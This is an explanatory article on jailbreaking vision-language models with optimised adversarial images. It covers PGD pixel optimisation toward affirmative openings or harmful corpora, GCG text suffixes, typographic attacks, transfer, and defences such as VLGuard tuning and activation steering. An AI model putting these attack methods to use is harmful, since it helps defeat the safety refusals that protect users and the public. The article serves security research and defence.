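# Adversarial image perturbations as jailbreaks of vision-language models, and the cost of adversarial training against them

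## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what safety tuning protects

A vision-language model (VLM), often called a multimodal large language model, is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and an input that makes a model comply anyway is called a jailbreak. Early jailbreaks were mostly text prompts written by people, but images can also be jailbreaks. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who can read a model's weights can adjust the pixels of a picture until the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse.

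An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker finds by optimisation and that makes a model misbehave. The obvious countermeasure is adversarial training, which generates these attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests despite them. The path an image takes through the model explains both why the attack works and why adversarial training is slow with images.

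### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that appears throughout this literature, shows in its simplest form how an image reaches the language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which has three parts: a vision encoder that turns an image into feature vectors, a projector that translates those vectors for the language model, and the language model itself, Vicuna v1.5, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In the 7-billion version, the language model holds more than 95% of all parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

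When a user uploads a photograph, the software pads it to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder, a vision transformer from the CLIP family, cuts the square into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and can use information from every other patch to do so. CLIP was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, so its features already carry some of the meaning that a caption would. The projector, two linear layers with a non-linear function between them, maps each vector to 4,096 numbers, the width of the 7-billion-parameter model's own token embeddings; *OnceSelect* (2026) gives these dimensions for a standard LLaVA-1.5 set-up. The resulting 576 vectors are the image tokens.

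For text, the model splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a table that holds one embedding per vocabulary entry. The image tokens and text embeddings then form a single sequence. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes the order in LLaVA-1.5 as a fixed system prompt, then the image, then the user's text. Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so every word of the request and of the answer can draw on the image, but the request cannot change the model's internal representation of the image. This makes it at least conceivable that one image could affect many requests.

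The image tokens correspond to no entry in the vocabulary, so no sequence of words could give the language model the same inputs. A photograph of a car does not yield the embedding of the word "car". Neo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the projector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. The tokens still carry information about the picture. In their own experiments, Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens at an object's location and just around it, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector, and LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention 72% of the objects it had previously described. In the later layers, the representations at the image token positions also drift towards words that fit the picture.

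Some VLMs instead use the discrete designs described in *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026). These replace each feature vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so the output no longer varies smoothly with the input. But nearly all modern VLMs use continuous image tokens, according to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026).

The basic LLaVA recipe is still in use. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, keeps the sequence of encoder, two-layer projector and language model, but accepts images of varying size and merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025). In October 2026, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues joined the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to the text-only models GLM 5.2 and 5.3 by training only a 50-million-parameter projector (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*).

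### From image tokens to an answer, and back

At the last position of the sequence the language model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It selects one token, appends it, and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer y with L tokens, given an image x and a request q, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) · p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, q, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

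In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaVA by maximising this quantity over example answers. The model generates refusals the same way it generates other answers. After a harmful request, a safety-tuned model puts most of its probability on openings that decline, and much less on openings that comply. Some services add filters around the model, but its weights contain no separate mechanism that inspects a request and blocks it. Refusal is a matter of degree, and in one demonstration Qi and colleagues measured it by sampling 100 outputs per instruction and counting the refusals.

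The same formula can run backwards. Take as the loss 𝓛 = −log p(y | x, q), which falls as the answer y becomes more likely. Write Z for the encoder's features and H for the image tokens. Every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable, so the chain rule gives

∂𝓛/∂x = ∂𝓛/∂H · ∂H/∂Z · ∂Z/∂x

A 336 × 336 colour image consists of 338,688 numbers, and one backward pass computes the direction in which a small change to each number would make the chosen answer more likely. An attacker uses these gradients to change the image while keeping the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training, which changes the weights and keeps the data fixed. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the pixels within an allowed range.

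Text tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually along a gradient and has to try substitutions instead. Images also offer far more possible inputs. In MiniGPT-4, another early VLM, a 224 × 224 image takes up 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, but at most 10^128 combinations of 32 text tokens drawn from a dictionary of 10,000 words. The size of the image space does not prove that it contains harmful inputs, but together with the gradient it makes searching for them much easier.

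### Where the refusals come from

Safety tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the desired answers, some of which can be refusals, and raise the probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a preference model to imitate human judgements of answers, then adjust the language model towards outputs that the preference model scores highly. Vicuna received only supervised instruction tuning, on about 150,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, whereas LLaMA-2-Chat also went through RLHF, as Liu and colleagues point out in the LLaVA-1.5 paper. A VLM described as "safety-tuned" may be built on either kind of language model, which affects how to interpret the results of attacks on it.

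LLaVA-1.5's own training covered visual question answering, text reading, region descriptions and conversation, but included no dedicated safety data. Its refusals are largely inherited from Vicuna, and they are weaker than Vicuna's. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same harmful requests, without images, to several VLMs and to the language models they were built on. They also tried the requests with an added instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase. The figures are the percentage of requests that the model did not refuse.

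| Model | Plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | With the added instruction | Unsafe questions (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.50 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 7B | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on LLaMA-2-Chat | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.50 |

The training data was part of the cause. An automatic classifier flagged 247 harmful samples in LLaVA's training set, and retraining without them improved safety, but not to Vicuna's level. LLaVA-1.5 also accepted more harmless questions that sound dangerous, which suggests it had become more compliant in general. It still refused more than 90% of plain harmful requests, so an attacker has to overcome those refusals.

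The third kind of safety data pairs images with text. Zong and colleagues selected 2,000 training images for their dataset VLGuard, 977 of them harmful. Each harmless image came with one acceptable and one unacceptable request, and each harmful image came with a single request and an answer explaining the problem. Tuning on these roughly 3,000 pairs sharply reduced the success of several attacks that need no access to the weights, often to near zero, with little loss of helpfulness. Current practice also trains on preferences. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) trains first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones.

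### What the tuning leaves open

All these methods lower an average loss over a dataset, so they shape behaviour on inputs like the examples in it. How far the effect extends to other inputs has to be tested, and it can be surprisingly narrow. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they ask for an answer in text or as a point or box drawn on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the point or box requests, depending on the domain. Fine-tuning on refusals of such requests closed much of the gap, including on a benchmark held out of the training, so the training does generalise to some extent.

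Refusals can also depend on features of an image that have nothing to do with the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank picture to harmless but sensitive questions. Refusals rose by 23 to 51 percentage points on three of four commercial models and by a similar amount on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, while several other open models showed no such rise. The size of the effect varied with the picture's colour and pixel count. The experiment included no adversarial images, and the blank picture made models more cautious, so the results are not evidence that attacks succeed. They do make it more plausible that an optimiser could find image features that reduce refusals.

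Safety tuning improves a model's average behaviour, but an attacker who optimises an image searches directly for an input where the tuning fails. None of the tuning methods above guarantees that no such input exists. The record on image classifiers gives little reason for optimism, since Qi and colleagues describe defence against adversarial images as an open problem after a decade of work.

### Attackers, bounds and success rates

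How serious an attack is depends on what the attacker may change. Most studies set a perturbation bound, written ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Formally, the adversarial image x′ and the original x must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left-hand side is the largest difference in any single colour value. With ε = 16/255 each value may move by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range, and a photograph remains recognisable. An unconstrained attack has no such bound: it may start from random noise and end in any valid image. The bound matters when the attacker needs the picture to look innocent, for instance to slip it past a person. A user who wants to jailbreak a model on their own computer has no reason to respect it.

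The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it has white-box access. LLaVA's developers published its checkpoints, and much larger open-weight models are now available. Qwen3-VL's largest version has 235 billion parameters, and the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Gemma 4 and the 310-billion-parameter MiMo-V2.5 among the models of April 2026 that accept images. A developer who releases weights must assume that attackers will optimise against the final, defended version. Outsiders have no gradients for a model behind a commercial interface and can at best hope for transfer, where an image optimised on one model also works against another.

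An attacker may optimise an image for one request or aim for a universal adversarial image that works with many. The universal image is the more practical threat because one person can compute it and share the file with people who lack the skills to make one.

Researchers measure an attack's success by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attacked model gives a harmful answer. A judge, which can be a simple rule or a trained model, decides which answers count as harmful. Zong and colleagues counted any answer that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, even gibberish, and also ran a classifier as a check. Zhang and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. Two ASR figures are comparable only if they use the same judge and the same set of requests.

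### Pixel noise and pictures of words

Some image jailbreaks require no optimisation. FigStep renders a harmful instruction as text in an image, and the attack from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench moves harmful keywords from the text prompt into an image. The text is legible to people, and the VLM can read it because reading text in images is one of its ordinary skills. The attacker needs an image editor and no gradients, so these typographic attacks work in black-box settings.

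Attacks that present a harmful request as a picture work because the model learned to refuse such requests as text. Developers can collect or generate such pictures and add them to the training data. Optimised pixel noise, by contrast, contains no readable request. The harmful request usually appears as plain text beside the image, and the noise makes the model less likely to refuse it than it normally would be. Developers cannot collect these perturbations in advance, because an attacker can compute new ones for the tuned model.

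In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a LLaVA model tuned on VLGuard against both kinds of attack. It withstood FigStep but failed against two white-box attacks, one that optimised the image and one that optimised a string of text added after the request.

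## How pixels are optimised to make a model comply

An attack on pixels combines a loss, which expresses the output the attacker wants, with a procedure that changes the pixels to lower that loss. Most of the attacks discussed here use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close variant. They differ mainly in the loss, which depends on the words the attacker chooses to make more likely.

### Two kinds of target

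Qi and colleagues chose whole harmful sentences. Their corpus consisted of 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and they searched for the image that makes these sentences most likely:

x_adv = argmin Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), with x in B

Here yᵢ is one of the sentences and B is the set of permitted images, which is either every valid image or, for the bounded attacks, only those within ε of a picture of a panda. The formula contains no request. The attacker adds a harmful request as text when using the finished image. The loss does not measure whether the model follows instructions, and Qi and colleagues were surprised that the image made it follow a wide range of them.

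Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, put the requests into the loss. They paired each harmful request qᵢ with a target answer aᵢ, which typically opens with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, and searched for the image that maximises

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, x)

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the negative log-probability. Images optimised on 25 request–answer pairs also worked on most of 100 requests outside the set. It was considerably harder to find a single perturbation that works when added to any picture of a given kind, which involved summing the loss over several pictures as well.

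*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) appeared shortly after the first version of Qi and colleagues' paper and describes a similar attack. Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure a model's worst-case behaviour, not to find a universal image. For each test, they chose a toxic phrase and optimised an image until the model began its answer with that phrase. This succeeded every time on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although the average distances they report from the original images (0.86 against 2.5 to 3.9) differ by a factor of only three to five.

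*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains the practical advantages of targeting an opening in text attacks. A complete target answer would fit only one request and would prescribe one wording when many others might be more natural for the model. An affirmative opening is short and easy to adapt to any request. After writing it, the model tends to continue complying, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. Computing the loss also takes little compute, because a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the attacker's target text, and the model does not have to generate an answer at each step.

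### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

Write x₀ for the starting image, α for the step size and 𝓛 for either loss. One iteration of PGD is

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t − α · sign(∂𝓛/∂x_t) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, +1 or −1. The clip function moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For a bounded attack, that range is x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε, and values must also stay between 0 and 1.

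With ε = 16/255 ≈ 0.0627 and α = 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, a single colour value that starts at 0.500 can lie anywhere between 0.4373 and 0.5627. If the gradient is positive, increasing the value would raise the loss, so the attack lowers the value by α, to 0.500 − 0.0039 = 0.4961. The table shows how the value changes if the gradient stays positive for 17 steps and then changes sign.

| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | Value after the move | Value after clipping |
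|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | + | 0.4961 | 0.4961 |
| 2 | 0.4961 | + | 0.4922 | 0.4922 |
| 16 | 0.4412 | + | 0.4373 | 0.4373 |
| 17 | 0.4373 | + | 0.4333 | 0.4373 |
| 18 | 0.4373 | − | 0.4412 | 0.4412 |

At step 17 the move would take the pixel past its lower limit, so clipping sets it to that limit. At step 18 the gradient has changed sign because the other pixels have changed, so the pixel becomes brighter again.

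The method is powerful because it runs the same calculation for every colour value at once. For small steps, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each value's gradient multiplied by its change. If every value moves by α against its gradient, the loss falls by about α · Σ|gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the gradient for value j. Under this approximation, no other step that moves each value by at most α lowers the loss more. Suppose, for illustration, that the 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image have an average gradient size of 0.001. Moving each value by just 1/255 would then lower the loss by about 338,688 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 1.3 and make the target text almost four times as likely. The approximation is good only near the current image, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step.

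Carlini and colleagues set ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, so high that it had no effect, and stopped after at most 500 steps for each target. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, each on a batch of eight sentences, to produce a universal image. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole model.

### Why a narrow corpus can have a broad effect

Qi and colleagues explain the breadth of their attack by comparing it to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a language model by optimising part of its input on examples of a desired behaviour, without changing the model's weights. The effect can be comparable to fine-tuning. In the attack, the adversarial image is the learned input. The 66 sentences serve as examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the model generalises from them as it might from a few examples of a harmless task. The attacker has less freedom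 than a developer who tunes vectors directly, because the image tokens must come from an actual image.

This is their interpretation, since their experiments measured outputs rather than internal states, but the outputs fit it. The corpus contained attacks on groups and hostility towards humanity, yet the image also made the model more likely to comply with requests for disinformation and help with violent crime. Niu and colleagues' results also fit this interpretation. On MiniGPT-4, images optimised for one request succeeded on that request 77.5% of the time, while an image optimised for 25 requests succeeded on 92% of new ones. Different harmful requests therefore seem to have something in common that a single image can exploit.

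Later research has examined the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) generated 16 adversarial images with PGD and masked random subsets of their image tokens to estimate how much each token contributed to an affirmative opening. They then left the user's request empty, compared the activations with and without the most influential tokens, and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. Subtracting this direction while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate of unconstrained attacks from 54% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 and from 76% to 15% on Qwen2-VL.

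Because Wang and colleagues found the direction without any request, the result supports the idea that an adversarial image changes the model's general state. But MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of requests with an ordinary image, and to only 9% under attack once the direction was subtracted. The subtraction therefore did more than cancel the attack, and the direction may partly represent harmful answers in general.

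*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) optimised images so that the activations of an unmodified model matched those of a steered one. Steering means changing a model's activations directly, which requires control over its internal computation. The images came close to the effect of steering and sometimes exceeded it. Pixels can therefore produce this kind of internal change, although the experiment used a loss designed for that purpose.

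It is less clear what changes inside the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. They compared activations at the last input token for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The three groups were clearly separable, and many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. The images that led to harmful answers had moved the activations further from the "refused" group towards the "answered" group. Only one of the attacks tested was gradient-based, and most of the images were ordinary pictures or pictures of words. Some separation between refused and answered requests is also expected, because the model uses the activations at that position to choose the first word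 of its answer.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that jailbreaking images move a model's activations in a special direction. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless and jailbreaking images moved the activations in almost the same direction, with an overlap of 0.949 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the jailbreaking images moved them further. Subtracting the shared direction restored refusals, whereas subtracting an equally large random vector did not. One interpretation is that a jailbreaking image exaggerates an effect that any image has. That would fit Wei and colleagues' report that even a blank image raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one dataset. These findings are compatible with the prompt-tuning explanation but do not test it directly. A direct test would compare an optimised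 image with freely tuned vectors in the same model.

### Pixels against words

If the image works as a learned prompt, a text prompt might achieve the same. With either, the attacker needs a method for finding useful inputs, because there are too many possible texts or images to try one by one. Images offer far more possible inputs than texts of the same length, even when the perturbation is bounded. With ε = 16/255, each colour value can take up to 33 levels, which allows as many as 10^228,579 versions of a MiniGPT-4 image.

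Carlini and colleagues showed how poor the methods for attacking models through text were in early 2023. They used brute force to find short token sequences that made GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely word, then gave the same task to two existing text optimisers. Every case had a known solution, but the better optimiser, ARCA, solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore no evidence that a model was robust. Since images could already make aligned models produce harmful text, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would succeed too.

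Zou and colleagues presented one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the following month. It adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string one token at a time. Gradients give an estimate of how the loss would change if another vocabulary entry replaced a given token. The estimate is rough because gradients are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to list promising replacements for every position. It then tests a random sample of them, using a forward pass for each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. An iteration can take hundreds of forward passes and changes at most one token, whereas an iteration of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass and can change every pixel.

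This difference explains most of the computation that text attacks need. Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4 by replacing the 32 image tokens with 32 text tokens and minimising the same loss on the same corpus. The text attack took about 12 times the computation and still ended with a higher loss than an image bounded by ε = 16/255. They cautioned that nothing guarantees this advantage and that better text optimisers might narrow it. Their text attack used the algorithm from AutoPrompt, an older method that considers replacements at only one position per step. In Zou and colleagues' test on Vicuna, AutoPrompt made the model produce 25% of the target strings, while GCG made it produce 88%. The MiniGPT-4 comparison therefore used a text optimiser that soon turned out to be weak.

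Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) compared image attacks with GCG in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon, an early-fusion model, meaning one trained from the start on text and images in one shared set of tokens. Both methods needed about 100 steps for a successful attack. They estimated the compute required by counting how often the model processes each added token, with a backward operation counting as three forward ones.

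| | Image attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Added tokens | 1,024 | 20 |
| Passes per step | 1 forward, 1 backward | 512 forward, 1 backward |
| Forward token operations | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Backward token operations | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Weighted total | 400,000 | 1,060,000 |

By this count, the image attack takes 38% as much computation as GCG, which Rando and colleagues round to a third. Twenty tokens over 100 steps make 2,000 backward operations, not 20,000, but the correction barely affects the total. The estimate leaves out the request and the target answer, which GCG must also process for each of its 512 candidates, so the real difference is probably larger. This difference is not comparable with the factor of 12 on MiniGPT-4, where the image took up only as many tokens as the text.

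Experiments on Chameleon also test whether the number of possible images is what matters. Chameleon converts each image into discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that conversion. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the "shortcut", that approximates the conversion with a smooth function. With the shortcut in place, they found a successful image for about 70% of requests, against 64% for GCG. When they gave the same images to the model without the shortcut, the success rate fell to 0% for one version of the shortcut and 47.5% for the other, both below GCG. The set of possible images was the same in all these experiments, but the gradient described the attacked model less accurately once the shortcut was removed.

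Evidence also suggests that the texts an attacker needs exist but are hard to find. Niu and colleagues optimised an image against a VLM built on LLaMA-2, took the resulting image tokens and looked up the vocabulary entries with the most similar embeddings. From these they assembled 20 random strings, which jailbroke the text-only LLaMA-2 on 93% of test requests, compared with 84% for GCG. Niu and colleagues describe the conversion as almost free, but this ignores the computation needed to optimise the image.

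Text optimisers have not fully caught up with image optimisers. The 2026 paper on probe-based steering still tested its loss on images, on the grounds that text optimisation was too weak to show whether a loss works. The advantage of images is well supported in the models tested, but it exists because adversarial images are easier to search for, so a better search method for text could reduce it further.

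### What an affirmative opening leaves open

An attack that targets only the opening makes no direct attempt to control the rest of the answer. If o is the opening and r the remainder, the probability of the whole answer is

p(o, r | x, q) = p(o | x, q) · p(r | x, q, o)

Optimising the loss only makes the model more likely to begin with the target text. The attacker relies on the model to continue as it began, but a model can agree first and then refuse. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few of their text attacks on Vicuna. In one case the model produced the abusive phrase they had targeted, then said it was joking and offered polite help. Their automatic check counted this as a success because it looked only for the phrase.

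The success rate depends heavily on the wording of the target opening. On Chameleon, images optimised for "Sure" alone succeeded for at most 19% of requests, compared with about 70% when the opening also restated the request. A model can output "Sure" and then continue on a different topic. Adding a loss term that made refusals less likely did not improve the success rate, and with one of the two shortcuts it reduced the rate from 71% to 44%.

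An answer that never turns into a refusal may still contain little of what the attacker asked for. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave a direct harmful answer, partly described the image, or merely repeated or rephrased the request. When they tried images from other models on the VLM InstructBLIP, they reported a success rate of 33%, but direct answers made up only 6 percentage points of it. In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that attacks designed to maximise the success rate often produce answers that get past safety filters without substantial harmful content. They propose measuring separately how often an answer fulfils the attacker's intent.

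The corpus loss of Qi and colleagues raises the probability of complete harmful sentences, so it does not rely on fixed openings. Its weakness is that it is unrelated to any request, so whether the model then follows instructions depends entirely on generalisation.

Fixed openings work worst on models that do not write from left to right. Diffusion VLMs start with a blank answer and fill it in over several rounds, using context from both sides. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GPO-V* that two such models often started with the targeted agreement but moved to a refusal as the unsafe content emerged. Attacks with fixed openings succeeded in 1% to 11% of cases. Optimising the probabilities of words across the whole answer raised the success rate to between 80% and 93%. LLaVA and similar models usually refuse in the first few words, so a forced opening is much more likely to stop them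 refusing.

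## What the images achieve against safety-tuned models

Safety-tuned models answer some harmful requests even when nobody attacks them, so an attack's success rate means little without the same model's rate without the attack. Qi and colleagues measured both rates on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, whose language model is Vicuna. They compiled 40 harmful requests in four categories: attacks on identity groups, disinformation, violence and crime, and hostility towards humanity as a whole. They sampled ten answers to each request with an ordinary picture, with images optimised under three perturbation bounds, and with an image optimised without a bound. They then checked by hand whether each answer contained what the request had asked for. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

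| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial, unconstrained | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The attack clearly works, but MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of requests for disinformation or violence when given an ordinary picture. Under the tightest bound on the perturbation, the attack more than doubled the compliance rate for requests involving identity attacks but added only 10 percentage points for disinformation. Each figure is a share of answers, so a user who repeats a request can expect a higher chance of getting at least one compliant answer than the table shows, with or without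 the attack.

The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests in the four categories. If that is the split, the overall rate rises from about 40% with the ordinary picture to 67% at ε = 16/255 and 82% with the unconstrained image. The last column would then cover only three requests, and its fall from 73.3% to 53.3% as the bound loosens would be a difference of six answers out of 30. Loosening the bound cannot raise the lowest loss an attacker can reach, because every image allowed under a tighter bound is still allowed. But the loss measures only how likely the model is to write the 66 sentences in the corpus, so a lower loss may not mean more success on other requests.

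Qi and colleagues also ran an automated test on 1,225 text openings from the benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. Software scored each continuation on six attributes, such as threats and profanity, and counted it as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate rose from 34.8% with an ordinary picture to 53.6% with an adversarial image at ε = 16/255 and 67.2% at ε = 64/255. They ran the same test on a LLaVA model whose language model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, had gone through RLHF as well as instruction tuning. Its rate rose from 9.2% to 52.3% with the most effective of the four adversarial images.

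The stronger safety tuning therefore made less difference under attack, where the gap between the two models shrank from about 26 points to 15. However, toxicity is a loose proxy for jailbreaking, because an insult counts as toxic while calm, accurate instructions for a crime may not.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested white-box attacks much more broadly in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images against 30 VLMs, one at a time. The models combined several vision encoders with language models ranging from Vicuna to Llama 3 Instruct. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and how useful the answers were. Every attack succeeded against the model it targeted in fewer than 500 gradient steps, and safety training of the language model made no noticeable difference to the number of steps. The images were also universal,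 since they worked on requests outside the set used for optimisation.

The developers of these VLMs did no safety tuning after attaching the vision encoder, so the result shows only that refusals inherited from the language model offer little protection. A separate test is needed to show whether safety tuning the finished VLM works better.

### Attacks on a model tuned with VLGuard

Yin and colleagues ran such a test on two LLaVA-1.5 checkpoints that Zong and colleagues had tuned on VLGuard and released. They optimised new adversarial inputs against each checkpoint with full access to its weights.

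One of the image attacks was ImgJP, Niu and colleagues' method for making affirmative openings more likely, which was optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 others. The other was Qi and colleagues' corpus-based attack, which Yin and colleagues tested on the original 40 requests. Neither attack limited the size of the perturbation. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, was told to count only answers with detailed harmful content, not those that merely agreed to help. The table gives success rates in percent and also includes the text attack GCG and two attacks that use pictures of words.

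| Attack | 7B, original | 7B, after VLGuard | 13B, original | 13B, after VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (image) | 75.0 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 36.0 |
| Corpus-based (image) | 42.5 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 |
| GCG (text) | 62.0 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 26.0 |
| FigStep (picture of words) | 40.0 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench (picture with keywords) | 21.6 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 |

VLGuard stopped almost all attacks that use legible pictures. It also reduced the corpus-based attack from 17 successful requests to 4 on the 7B model and from 22 to 3 on the 13B model. ImgJP's average success rate across the two models hardly changed, from 67% to 62%, because it rose on the 7B model and fell substantially on the 13B model.

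GCG shows the same pattern even though it optimises text, so the rise on the 7B model is less likely to have come from one unusually effective image. The cause may lie in the two tuned checkpoints, but two are too few to show whether size matters. Yin and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no measure of variation between optimisation runs.

In the table, VLGuard safety tuning greatly weakened one white-box image attack but did not reliably weaken the other. Their conclusion that VLGuard cannot defend against white-box attacks is therefore too broad. Such uneven protection is still a serious failure for a developer who releases weights, since an attacker can choose the method that works.

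The loss functions may explain this result. ImgJP's loss includes harmful requests, so it directly rewards images that overcome the refusals learned from VLGuard. The corpus-based attack relies instead on generalisation, which safety tuning may disrupt. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because the two attacks also differed in their test requests and number of iterations.

A result on a newer model fits the same explanation. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried the corpus-based attack on Qwen2-VL-7B with full access to the weights. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests from the benchmark AdvBench, the same as with no attack, and on a second benchmark, SafeBench, it lowered the success rate from 18.4% to 1.0%. The model was still far from robust, because an attack that optimised an image and a text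 suffix together reached 70% and 98% on the same benchmarks. Cui and colleagues ran the corpus-based attack only as a baseline for their own method, and more careful tuning might have improved it. The failure of one image attack is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand others.

Comparisons between studies are harder still. Yin and colleagues measured a 35% success rate for the unconstrained corpus-based image on MiniGPT-4 13B. Qi and colleagues had used the same attack and the same 40 requests, and their figures imply a rate of about 82%. Even their rate for an ordinary picture was higher than 35%. The studies used different judges and sampled answers differently, and either difference could explain much of the gap. Yin and colleagues also give no rates for ordinary images, so readers cannot work out how much the attacks added to their figures.

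### Early evidence of transfer, and the blank-image problem

Qi and colleagues tested transfer between three models. They optimised each image on one model, the surrogate, and then tested it on all three as targets. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations in the RealToxicityPrompts test. Each row after the first gives the results for one surrogate. The three entries where the surrogate and target are the same are white-box results.

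| Surrogate | MiniGPT-4 as target | InstructBLIP as target | LLaVA (LLaMA-2-Chat) as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA (LLaMA-2-Chat) | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

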